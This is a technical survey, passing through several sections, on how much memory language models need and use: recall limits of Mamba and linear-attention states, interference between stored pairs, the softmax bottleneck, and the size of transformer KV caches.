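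Quotation is the exception in prose, because a later chapter can repeat any earlier sentence word for word. To be ready for every possible quotation, a model must store the entire text, but it needs fewer than the 15.6 bits per token that random tokens require. A language model averaged a code length of 3.7 bits per token on the Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues used. At that rate, a 200,000-token novel takes 740,000 bits, and Mamba-130M's nominal capacity could hold twelve such novels. The memory required still grows in proportion to the text, but at about a quarter of the rate for random tokens. Famous lines take even fewer bits because the weights already store them.

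Names in code fall in between. A program must spell a variable's name the same way each time, so a summary of the name isn't enough, but a descriptive name such as "total_price" carries far less information than a random string of the same length. A program can also use a name many times after defining it once.

The perplexities that Arora and colleagues report imply that about 7% of tokens in the Pile are recall tokens, which indicates how often ordinary text calls for exact repetition. The table converts the results for their larger models, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, to bits. The last column gives the accuracy on documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In that test, the model read 1,920 tokens of a filing and then the name of a field, such as "Type of Test:", and had to continue with the value in the filing.

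| Model | Loss on recall tokens | Loss on other tokens | Correct FDA values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.80 | 3.02 | 73% |
| Based | 0.90 | 3.05 | 24% |
| Mamba | 0.97 | 3.05 | 13% |

Mamba's average loss was 0.04 bits per token higher than the transformer's, and more than a quarter of that difference came from the 7% of tokens that repeat a rare pair. In models a quarter of the size, the share was about two fifths. Exact recall therefore accounts for a disproportionate part of the difference between architectures, even in ordinary text. The FDA documents show how much exact recall can matter to a reader who needs one particular value. But 1,920 tokens contain at most 30,000 bits, so insufficient state size does not explain the fixed-state models' low scores.

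The 7% figure is only a rough guide to the need for long memory. The repeated pair may have occurred ten tokens earlier, within even a short window. The definition also leaves out many words that depend on a distant fact. In the story about the key, for example, the last word completes the pair "the piano", which is probably too common in the training data to count as rare.

On question answering, Jelassi and colleagues found a pattern closer to what a memory limit would produce. They tested the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The two models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs got longer. The test had only 50 questions per length, and the paragraphs were again far too short to fill the state.

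Zhou describes random pairs as a worst case and leaves open what the limit would be for natural language. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, are similarly cautious. In their tests, a small model with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong. Adding one layer of full attention eliminated the errors, but it also gave the model far more memory. Their argument for combining a fixed-size state with full attention assumes that a model can identify, as it processes a text, which details it must store exactly. They report mixed evidence for this from the wording of real texts, and don't know how often ordinary text meets the condition.

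A more direct measurement would count the distinct earlier details that later tokens depend on, in documents of different lengths. If the count doubles whenever the length doubles, the state must grow in proportion to the text. With β = 0.8, the state would grow by a factor of 1.7 per doubling. Starting from the same state size at 1,000 tokens, a million-token text would then need about a quarter of the memory that proportional growth would require.

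## Do trained models use the capacity their state has?

In the previous section's recall tests, models failed on lists that their states had ample room to store, so nominal capacity is a poor guide to what a model can remember. Researchers measure effective capacity by training models to store as much as they can and then measuring how much they recall.

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained six kinds of recurrent network, from the simplest design to the LSTM, to take in 64 random numbers and return them some steps later. Networks with at least 64 units per layer did so almost perfectly, and smaller ones of every design and depth recovered roughly one input number per hidden unit.

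At the time, this limit hardly mattered in practice. Networks with the same number of parameters reached nearly the same loss when predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, although the simple ones had more units than the gated ones. Collins and colleagues concluded that performance was limited by how much the parameters could store about the task, roughly five bits each, and that gated networks did better in practice because they were easier to train. However, forgetting a fact would barely change the average loss over characters.

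A similar rule holds for a linear state space model that receives a new random number at every step. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) scores each past input by how well a linear function of the state can reconstruct it, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The scores sum to at most the number of entries in the state. A state with 16 entries could keep the last 16 inputs exactly, or the last 32 with a score of 0.5 each.

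### How stored pairs blur together

Associative recall asks for more than the return of an input, because the model must find one value among many by its key. Without forgetting, the state of linear attention is the sum of all its stored pairs, S = Σ k_i v_iᵀ, and a query q retrieves

Sᵀq = Σ (q · k_i) v_i

A query returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. Suppose a story puts a ring in the piano, a letter in the clock and a knife in the stove. The model represents the ring by the key (1, 0), the letter by (0, 1) and the knife by (0.6, 0.8). A query for the ring returns piano + 0.6 × stove, and a query for the knife returns stove + 0.6 × piano + 0.8 × clock. The right place still has the largest weight, but each result also includes other places. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third key must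 overlap with at least one of the first two.

*Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal et al., 2026) states the general limit. Keys with d entries allow at most d perpendicular directions, so interference is inevitable once a head stores more than d pairs. A model can tolerate a lot of interference because it only needs to pick the right token, not reconstruct the value exactly. Suppose a head has 128-entry keys and values that point in random directions, and it stores 455 pairs. Two keys overlap by about 1/√128, or 0.09, so the 454 wrong values add up to a vector about 1.9 times as long as the right one. This vector also points in a random direction, so its overlap with any particular wrong token is typically only 0.17. Among 16,000 candidate tokens, the largest overlap is about 0.7, still below the right token's 1.

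Each added pair raises this noise a little, so recall declines gradually as the list gets longer. The number of pairs a state can hold is proportional to its size divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It falls slowly as the vocabulary grows, because there are more wrong tokens that might outscore the correct one by chance.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) derived the same rule for Mamba in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* by working out how trained one-layer models perform recall. The layer's short filter combines each token with its predecessor, so that key and value are in the same position. The layer then compresses both and adds their product to the state. To check this, they multiplied a trained model's state by its input and output matrices and recovered a readable table of which key went with which value.

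For random pairs, the errors from the other facts mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of the number of facts. In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign and add up. With this method, a state that grows linearly with the number of facts is therefore enough for nearly all lists, but guaranteeing recall for every possible list takes a state that grows with the square of that number. The lower bounds for recall show that no method can do better than linear growth, so a better design could improve only the constant factor.

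### What trained states hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured that constant in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained small models on lists of random pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. A model with S stored numbers retrieved about S/32 pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,768, it retrieved S/36, close to the S/37 expected if the state needed per pair grows in proportion to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Varying the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, or changing the number of heads that share the same state, had little effect. This removes a doubt about the experiments by Arora and colleagues, in which models with larger states often had more parameters too.

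The rule also held at a much larger size. One layer of the researchers' 340-million-parameter language models stores about 131,000 numbers, which should be enough for about 3,600 pairs. They trained a layer of this size on lists of up to 4,096 pairs, in a context of 16,000 tokens. Plain linear attention retrieved 3,018 pairs. DeltaNet, a variant that erases what the state returns for a key before writing the new value, retrieved 3,442.

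In the smaller vocabulary, a value carries 12 bits, so one pair per 32 numbers stores a little under 0.4 bits per number. A 16-bit number can nominally hold about 40 times as much, but much of that precision is useless here because interference from other pairs obscures the finer digits. Still, a full state could explain why small Mamba models fell behind on 4,096-token passages from books only if it held less than 0.004 bits per number, about a hundredth of the 0.4 bits stored here.

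*Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared designs at a matched state size. A one-layer model read a list of word pairs from a vocabulary of 512, then 64 distracting words, then had to give the partners of eight words from the list. The linear attention layer and the state space layer each stored 8,448 numbers.

| Pairs in the list | Linear attention | State space model |
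|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 64 | 1.000 | chance |
| 128 | 0.993 | chance |
| 256 | 0.652 | chance |
| 512 | 0.340 | chance |

Linear attention's accuracies correspond to retrieving about 167 of 256 pairs and 174 of 512, so the layer seems to have reached its limit. Dennis and colleagues put the number of pairs it can keep apart at 264, one for each key entry across its 22 heads. The layer writes to its state at every position, including the distracting words, so a list of 128 pairs already causes 336 writes.

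The state space model failed more abruptly, falling from near-perfect accuracy at 32 pairs to chance at 64. Tripling its state raised accuracy at 64 pairs to 0.613 but left it at chance from 128 pairs onward. This sudden collapse suggests that training failed to find a solution, because a model whose state is merely too small should still recall some of the pairs, as linear attention did with 512. Each result comes from a single training run, so the collapse might have occurred at a different number of pairs in another run.

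The capacities were measured on different tasks, so comparing them requires some care. The table converts them to a common unit by counting only correct answers.

| Model and task | Stored numbers | Items recalled | Numbers per item | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, random pairs | 1,024 | about 32 | 32 | 0.4 |
| DeltaNet, 4,096 random pairs | 131,000 | 3,442 | 38 | 0.4 |
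| Linear attention, copying 4,096 random tokens | 131,000 | 3,743 | 35 | 0.4 |
| Linear attention, 512 word pairs after distractors | 8,448 | 174 | 49 | 0.2 |

Small experiments give conflicting results about which designs recall best. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, plain linear attention was among the best, and gated versions learned more slowly. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), plain linear attention did poorly with only 16 or 24 pairs, while the accuracy of a gated version rose steadily with its state size.

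How a model reads its state matters too. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) uses a task in which a model must compare the current item with the one N steps back. An LSTM and a simpler linear recurrent network, each with a state of 512 numbers, succeeded at every N. Linear attention and a selective state space model got worse as N grew, even with 512 numbers. Both retrieve items by content, which helps little in finding the item at a particular position.

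### What ordinary training leaves unused

The one-layer models were trained only on recall. To find out what language models learn from ordinary text, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave pretrained models a passage twice in a row and measured how often they correctly predicted the next token in the second copy. With a 2,048-token passage, a transformer was right 95% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. With a 4,096-token passage, DeltaNet did about as well as it would have without seeing the first copy.

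After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model, with a state of the same size, predicted 99.8% of the tokens in a 4,096-token copy. Further training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384 tokens, so the state had enough capacity for these copies. But the fine-tuned model is no longer much use as a language model, because its accuracy on unseen text fell from 49% to 22%.

This kind of recall rarely helps predict ordinary text. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same text, a smaller share than in the Pile. On these tokens, four linear-attention designs had a loss 0.17 to 0.32 bits higher than a transformer's, and on the rest they were about level. The designs were weakest at looking up distant exact matches. When a rare word came back after at least 512 tokens, their loss was 0.75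 to 1.2 bits higher than the transformer's if the same word came before it, and at most 0.3 bits higher if a different word did.

The researchers then tried to strengthen recall without changing the state. In the last fifth of training, they copied sentences to later places in the same text, which raised the share of recall tokens to 2.9%. They also adapted a method by Fang and colleagues, giving up to five times the normal weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the full context than with a short window. Together, the changes raised accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on average at extracting details from documents and by 5.2 points at answering questions. Perplexity on two ordinary language tests got modestly worse, rising by 2.0.

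One design, Kimi Delta Attention, reached 48.9% on extraction with both changes applied throughout training, close to the 52.1% of a transformer with standard training. Transformers also benefit from this kind of training, so a gap might remain if both models received it. The reweighting favours tokens for which the model already benefits from distant context, so it cannot teach the model to use a clue it has not yet begun to use.

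### Deciding what to keep

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested two Mamba-2 models with seven to eight billion parameters on phone book lookup. The prompt named the person before the list, so the models had very little to store, but accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. The label didn't add to what the model had to store, so state size can't explain the difference.

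They traced the problem to the gates, which set how strongly each token changes the state. They ran the model on the same phone book with and without the flag, then copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the flagged run into the unflagged run. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Increasing those ten gates by a constant factor made recall nearly perfect, and decreasing them made it nearly zero. This identifies the cause but doesn't provide a practical fix, because choosing which gates to change requires knowing which entry matters.

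The gates respond too late because each layer computes them from the current token's representation, which takes several layers to reflect what the question asked for. A simple classifier could tell the target entry from the others after one or two layers with the flag, but only after nearly ten without it, and the gates lagged further behind. The copied gate values helped mostly in the early and middle layers, so by the time a gate reflects that an entry matters, some of the layers best placed to store the number have already processed it.

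Park and Yang found a similar weakness in pretrained recurrent models. They gave the models lists of short fictional biographies and told them beforehand whom the question would be about. Of the families they tested, only RWKV-7, a recurrent design with a matrix-valued state, reliably benefited from the notice, and it was mostly matching the name. In the largest version, telling the model to remember a person raised recall of that person by 46 points, and telling it to *ignore* the person raised recall by 35. After fine-tuning on 12,000 such lists, one RWKV-7 model's recall with no advance notice rose from 13% to 84% on lists of 64 biographies, so most of its capacity for this task had gone unused.

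### Too large for training, too small for recall

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stuffed Mamba* that extra capacity can do harm as well as go unused, because a state can be so large for its training texts that the model never learns to forget. Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens almost always found a five-digit number hidden in filler of that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was among the most recent tokens. A model that had run out of room would be expected to lose the oldest tokens first.

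The explanation is the same interference as in linear attention. Mamba-2 also keeps its items in one running sum, but it multiplies that sum by a factor α at every step, so older items fade. If α stays close to 1, the errors from earlier items accumulate until they swamp old and new items alike. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, three of the eight heads examined still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens.

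Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this by forcing the model to forget. Because the state is a sum, they could subtract the faded contribution of tokens older than a chosen window and leave the rest unchanged. This lowered the loss on long texts without further training. They also tracked a model as it trained on texts of 512 tokens. Its recall improved within 512 tokens and worsened beyond that, a form of overfitting, since training on short texts did not penalise the model for keeping everything.

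In experiments with models of several sizes and training texts of different lengths, each state size had a minimum training length for learning to forget. This minimum grows linearly, by about 5,200 tokens for every million numbers stored in the state. For the 370-million-parameter model, which stores about 12.6 million numbers, it is about 60,000 tokens, more than seven times the length its developers trained it on. The slope works out to one token of text for about every 190 stored numbers, while linear attention trained to copy kept one random token for every 35. The architectures differ, but the comparison again suggests that language-model training uses little of the state's capacity.

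A recall test can overflow a state that the model's training text never filled. In a 4,096-token web text, about 70 tokens complete a rare pair from earlier in the text. One layer of the models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained can hold thousands of pairs. The model doesn't know in advance which pairs will return, so it has to store more than 70, but still far fewer than would force it to discard any. A log file with 10,000 random entries would overflow the same layer, and the model would not have been trained to drop the entries that matter least.

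Park and Yang saw this happen in a controlled setting. They trained small RWKV-7 models from scratch on lists of random pairs, naming one key before each list. When the largest model was trained on lists of up to 512 pairs, it could hold most of them, and the advance notice raised its recall by at most 4 percentage points. When it was trained on lists of up to 1,024 pairs, the notice raised its recall by 79 points. They trained only one model for each setting, so the exact figures may shift, but the larger gain with longer lists is consistent with the account in *Stuffed Mamba*.

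Models can also forget too much. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, two designs with a separate decay gate for every channel recalled only 2,738 and 1,988 of them, although their states were as large as those of the best designs. Many of their channels never learned to keep old content almost unchanged and kept erasing it. Such models need training in retaining content, whereas longer training texts would help models that retain too much.

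### Larger states

The usual ways to enlarge a linear-attention state, such as adding heads or widening the values, also add parameters. Sieberling and colleagues instead gave each stored key-value pair a second, short key with E entries. This makes the state a three-dimensional block E times as large, and a query must match both keys to retrieve a value. In a recall test with small models, E = 16 let the model store about 16 times as many pairs with 8% more parameters outside the token embeddings.

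They then trained language models of 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters based on Gated DeltaNet, with E up to 8. The table compares average accuracy on six tasks that depend on recall.

| Model | State | Recall, 400 million parameters | Recall, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | standard | 26.2% | 36.1% |
| with second key added after pretraining | 8 times | 29.7% | 42.0% |
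| with second key from the start | 8 times | 33.1% | 44.4% |

A transformer with about 400 million parameters scored 41.6%, so making the state eight times larger closed less than half of the gap at that size. Other ways of enlarging the state helped less. At four times the standard size, larger heads, wider values and extra values per key scored 27.3% to 28.5%, compared with 31.1% for a second key. Some of these alternatives need so many parameters that the researchers had to shrink the rest of the model.

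The experiment also comes close to the direct test of storage, because E = 8 enlarges the state while adding only 1.2% to the parameters. On books, the standard Gated DeltaNet fell behind the transformer at a context of about 10,000 tokens. With E = 2 this happened considerably later, and with E = 8 the model was still ahead at 64,000 tokens. A storage limit would produce this pattern, but the standard state was large enough to store those 10,000 tokens verbatim. That would take at most 150,000 bits, and the state's roughly 3 million numbers could hold over a million bits at 0.4 bits each. Most likely, a larger state reduces interference and so makes retrieval easier to learn. The gains shrank with each doubling of E, and training with E = 8 took up to 30% longer.

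*Direct access attention* enlarges the state much more. It replaces the sum with a table. The signs of a key's 12 entries pick one of 4,096 cells in each head, and the model writes the value there. Pairs in different cells don't interfere, and the model recalled all 512 pairs in the test where linear attention recalled a third. Reading takes about a tenth of the computation because the model looks up only one cell per head. The table is also finite, but it can hold about 2.9 million numbers, 340 times as many as the linear-attention state. The results reported so far are only for this artificial task.

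Developers can also enlarge the state of a model they have already trained. In *StateX*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) merged the four heads of a gated linear attention model into one. This replaced four small matrices with one large matrix that has four times as many entries in total, without adding parameters. In Mamba-2, where the heads share a key, they widened the key from 128 to 512 entries. They enlarged only a few layers and trained on another 10 billion tokens, with texts of 64,000 tokens.

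The total state grew by half in both models. Compared with the same extra training without the enlargement, this raised accuracy at finding a hidden item in texts of up to 64,000 tokens from 26.0% to 42.2% for gated linear attention and from 33.2% to 39.2% for Mamba-2. The gains on document questions were small, from 43.7% to 45.1% for gated linear attention and from 49.5% to 50.1% for Mamba-2. Enlarging every layer made performance worse, because the layers had to start partly from scratch and 10 billion tokens were too few to retrain them all.

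Both methods of enlarging the state late avoid some of the mismatch that *Stuffed Mamba* describes, because the state grows when the training texts get longer. Sieberling and colleagues propose a general practice of pretraining with a small state on short texts, then enlarging it for the stages with long texts. This takes less compute, but adding the second key late has so far recovered only about half to three quarters of the gain from having it throughout.

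## Does the width of a single vector limit what a model can predict?

A larger state gives a model more room to store information about the past, but the model still computes each prediction from a single vector, whose length d is the width of the model. Recurrent networks, state space models and transformers all turn this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens, far more than d.

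### The softmax bottleneck

The last step of a language model stores a vector w_x of d numbers for each token x. If h is the vector that the model has computed from the context, the score of token x is h · w_x. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(x | context) = exp(h · w_x) / Σ_y exp(h · w_y)

Taking the logarithm undoes the exponential in the numerator:

log P(x | context) = h · w_x − z

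Here z is the logarithm of the sum, which is the same for every token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) arranges these values in a table with one row per context and one column per token. The table of scores h · w_x is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so it has rank at most d. This means that every row is a weighted sum of at most d basic rows. Subtracting z shifts each row by its own constant, which can raise the rank by at most one.

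Any table of log-probabilities the model can produce therefore has rank at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context, and adding layers or training text can't fix this. *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) traces the limit to the exponential in softmax, whose logarithm is linear. It proposes an output function that multiplies the exponential by a sigmoid, which lets the outputs exceed rank d + 1 without extra parameters.

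A four-word vocabulary and a model of width 2 are enough to show the problem. The table gives the correct probabilities in three contexts. In the castle context, a king and a peasant woman are the only people at home, and one of them has just opened the door.

| Context | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown: someone royal | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pronoun: someone called "he" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
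| Castle: the king or the peasant woman | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

In the crown context, "king" and "queen" need equal scores, and so do "man" and "woman". The vector h for that context must then be perpendicular to both w_king − w_queen and w_man − w_woman. In a plane, this puts the two differences on the same line. In the pronoun context, "king" must beat "queen" by the same margin as "man" beats "woman", so the differences are also equal:

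w_king − w_queen = w_man − w_woman

The four word vectors form a parallelogram, which *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives as a simple case of the bottleneck. In every context, the scores of "king" and "woman" now add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man", so

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

The correct probabilities in the castle context would require 0.24 on the left and 0.0001 on the right, which is impossible. A model that is exactly right in the other two contexts can do no better here than give each word 25%, which results in an excess loss of 0.86 bits. Adding one more entry to the vector, high for "king" and "woman" and low for the other two words, would solve the problem.

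### The mixture of softmaxes

When Yang and colleagues wrote their paper, models had widths in the hundreds. They suspected that the true table for natural language has a rank as high as the size of the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000. Nobody can check this directly, so they argued partly from intuition. If the rank were a few hundred, every meaning in the language would have to be a weighted sum of a few hundred basic meanings, and linguists know of no such set.

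Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, computes several vectors from the same context, applies the softmax to each, and averages the resulting probabilities with weights that also depend on the context. In the castle context, one softmax could give "king" 98% and another could give "woman" 98%, and their average would match the table exactly. The averaging must come after the softmax because an average of the vectors is another vector of width d.

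The table compares LSTMs that use the mixture to the best earlier results on two small collections, and to an ordinary LSTM on the much larger 1B Word collection. The two models in each row have similar numbers of parameters.

| Text | Perplexity with one softmax | Perplexity with the mixture | Gain, bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 51.1 | 47.7 | 0.10 |
| WikiText-2 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 0.12 |
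| 1B Word | 42.8 | 37.1 | 0.21 |

On Penn Treebank, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table from an ordinary model of width 400 had a rank of 400, while the table from the mixture, with a width of only 280, had a rank of 9,981. Adding softmaxes, up to 15, raised the rank and lowered the perplexity. The mixture did not help models that predicted characters, whose vocabulary is too small for the limit to apply. It took two to three times as long to train in most settings.

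The character test is good evidence that the bottleneck held these LSTMs back. The rank of 9,981 is weaker evidence about language, because rank counts every independent direction, however slight, so a table of rank 9,981 can be almost identical to one of rank 400.

### The limit at present widths

The theorem rules out a perfect table, but it doesn't identify which probabilities will be wrong. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for a vocabulary of any size. If the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and h points at the most likely token's vector, all tokens are about equally likely when h is very short. As h gets longer, the most likely token's probability rises smoothly towards 1, so some length gives the correct value. The geometry then determines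 the other tokens' probabilities, which may be wrong. In the castle context, a model of width 2 could give "king" its correct 49%, but could not also give "woman" its correct probability.

At realistic widths, the guarantee covers many more tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even random token vectors allow accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most likely tokens. They also derive an upper limit on that number for any set of token vectors.

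In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested the limit on real text. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and counted which tokens followed each string. Izzo then found the best table of scores with rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, letting every vector take any value. This table came far closer to the counts than any trained Pythia did, including the 12-billion-parameter model. The trained models' errors must therefore come mostly from something other than the width of the output.

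Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis of Yang and colleagues doesn't hold. The test is too small to support this, because 84,000 strings are a tiny fraction of the roughly 300 billion predictions that a Pythia model makes in training. Rare strings are also easy to fit, because few different tokens follow them. Izzo leaves open whether the low rank would persist with more strings.

Width may matter more for how a model learns than for what it can predict. In training, each prediction produces a correction to every token's score, and the output layer compresses these corrections to d numbers before they reach the rest of the model. Godey and Artzi found that this compression removes 95–99% of the size of the correction in models from GPT-2 to Qwen 3. A mixture of softmaxes doesn't avoid this, because its corrections also pass back through d numbers.

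Researchers trained eight models with the same transformer of width 4,096, varying only the width of the output vector from 32 to 4,096 numbers. Wider outputs always gave a lower loss. The widest model needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion. However, a narrow output limits both how much information about the text the vector can carry and which probabilities the model can represent, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

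Godey and Artzi therefore added an artificial language in which each text repeats one random symbol. A model of width 576 can represent this language perfectly, but learning it became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols training failed at every learning rate they tried. The cause may be that each symbol appeared too rarely, rather than lost corrections. The training text was fixed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and 300 times in the largest. In follow-up experiments in August 2026, adding output tokens that never occur in the text did not hurt learning.

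*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different output method, still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. The evidence suggests that at widths of a few thousand dimensions, the bottleneck has little effect on the probabilities of likely tokens, but it may distort those of unlikely ones. Nobody has settled whether it slows training.

### A narrow output and a large memory

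The softmax bottleneck limits each individual prediction, which is separate from the limit on how much the state can store. A model needs 15,600 bits of state to copy 1,000 random tokens, but its output vector only has to pick out one token at each step, and a width of 2 is enough for that in principle. A wider output vector also doesn't help if the state has lost information the prediction needs, such as who is in the castle.

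In the LSTMs of 2017, the vector used for prediction was also part of the memory, so it was easy to confuse the limit on the vector's width with the limit on memory. In a transformer the two are separate. Mistral 7B predicts from a vector of 4,096 numbers, while its KV cache can hold 268 million. The prediction vector never enters the cache, because each layer computes its keys and values from its input, and no layer reads the last layer's output. That vector therefore only needs to contain what is needed to predict the next token, and anything the model keeps for later tokens has to be in the earlier layers.

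### What one vector says about later tokens

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the future in small transformers with four layers of width 64. They trained the transformers on text from hidden Markov models, for which, as in the alarm example, they could calculate the ideal belief about the unseen state after every string.

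Their first source has three states and three tokens, and each state emits its own token about 77% of the time. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after all possible strings form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer to the three probabilities of the belief, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the strings and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which string, all points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

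This doesn't yet show that the vector contains information about later tokens, because in this source the probabilities of the next token already determine the belief. The second source, which is a better test, emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is a fair coin flip whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. A reader can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

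For this source, no single layer, including the last, contained the full pattern of beliefs. Shai and colleagues recovered it only when they combined the activations of all layers at a position. This fits the transformer's design, since a distinction that matters only later can disappear from the last vector without hurting the next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Koyena Pal and colleagues, in which a single vector predicted far-future tokens best when it came from a middle layer.

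A model can sometimes reach the lowest possible loss with fewer dimensions than the source has states. A Santa Fe text with 62 yes-or-no facts has 2^62 possible sets of facts, but a reader can predict it perfectly by keeping one number per fact. This contradicts the suggestion by Shai and colleagues that a model needs at least as many dimensions as the source has states. Their experiments used strings of at most ten tokens and sources with a handful of states, which is too small to show how a model compresses a belief over so many possibilities.

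*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measures the mutual information between a model's activations and the vectors it later predicts from. Activations have too many entries to estimate this directly, so the researchers trained a network to replace each set of activations with one code from a fixed list, then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. The codes discard detail, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

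How far ahead a prompt's activations carry information about later prediction vectors depends on the task. In text from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the model had to write a path through a network of points, the information stayed high. On short paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, possibly because the model worked backwards from the goal.

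These measurements used the activations of the whole prompt, so they describe the transformer's memory more than any one vector. In a separate test on web text that compared single positions, the last position contained most of the information that the last 16 carried about the next prediction. That is unsurprising for the next token, and it doesn't show how much information the same vector contains about a token a page later.

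At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold 65,536 bits, far more than the two halves of a 4,096-token passage from a book share, which is at most about 2,400 bits. At the 0.4 bits per number that linear attention achieved in recall tests, the vector would hold about 1,600 bits, slightly too few. But a transformer has little need to store all this information in one vector, because later positions can read from the cache.

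### How many dimensions the whole future takes

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extend the table of Yang and colleagues from the next token to longer futures. Each row still stands for a history, but each column now stands for a possible continuation and the token that follows it. If this larger table has low rank, a short vector for each history is enough to give the model's predictions after every continuation. Golowich and colleagues prove that the table has exactly low rank if and only if the model can be reproduced by a simple recurrent network whose state is a short vector, updated by a linear rule that depends on the token.

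They tested open models with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations. The table's components, sorted by size, shrank as a power of their position in the list, with an exponent of 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of components can approximate a table of any size to a given accuracy, but below 0.5 the number must grow with the table. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374 before training, so models learn the low rank. The softmax bottleneck doesn't explain it either, because it constrains only the next token.

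There are three problems with taking this as evidence that a small fixed state is enough. First, an exponent of 0.536 is barely above the threshold, so halving the remaining squared error in a very large table would take about 15,000 times as many components.

Rank also measures how many entries a state needs without measuring how precise each one must be. The one-number memory that stores a whole text in its decimal digits follows the kind of update rule in the theorem, so a state with few entries may still need unlimited precision.

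Finally, Golowich and colleagues drew the histories and continuations from different texts. A continuation taken from another document will almost never depend on where this story's key is, so the table shows little about the details that a model must store exactly. Pairing each history with questions about its own contents would be a harder test.

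## How much growing memory do transformers and hybrid models need?

A transformer's KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, faster than predictive information grows on any estimate so far. Much recent work on long texts tries to slow the cache's growth without losing the model's recall.

### The size of one cache

Kimi K3 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), a context window of a million tokens. It has a growing cache in only 24 of its 93 layers. Each of the 24 stores one short vector per token and computes the keys and values from it. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, calculated the size of this cache. They had no published figure for the length of the vector, so they assumed 512 entries. At 16 bits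 per entry, this gives

24 × 512 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token

or 24 GiB (about 26 billion bytes) for 1,048,576 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues put the saving at 107-fold, but their comparison is with full attention in all 93 layers and uncompressed keys and values. If all 93 layers stored the short vectors, the cache would take 93 GiB, so the fixed-state layers alone save a factor of 3.9.

At 15.6 bits per token, the text itself takes up only 2 million bytes, so the cache is about 12,600 times as large. The predictive information is smaller still. With c = 4 and β = 0.8, two stretches of a million tokens share 82,000 bits, less than half of what the cache stores for a single token. The steepest fit by Chen and colleagues, extended to that length, gives about 410,000 bits, or what the cache stores for two tokens. Most of the cache therefore serves to make the past quick to look up, and in principle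 it could be much smaller.

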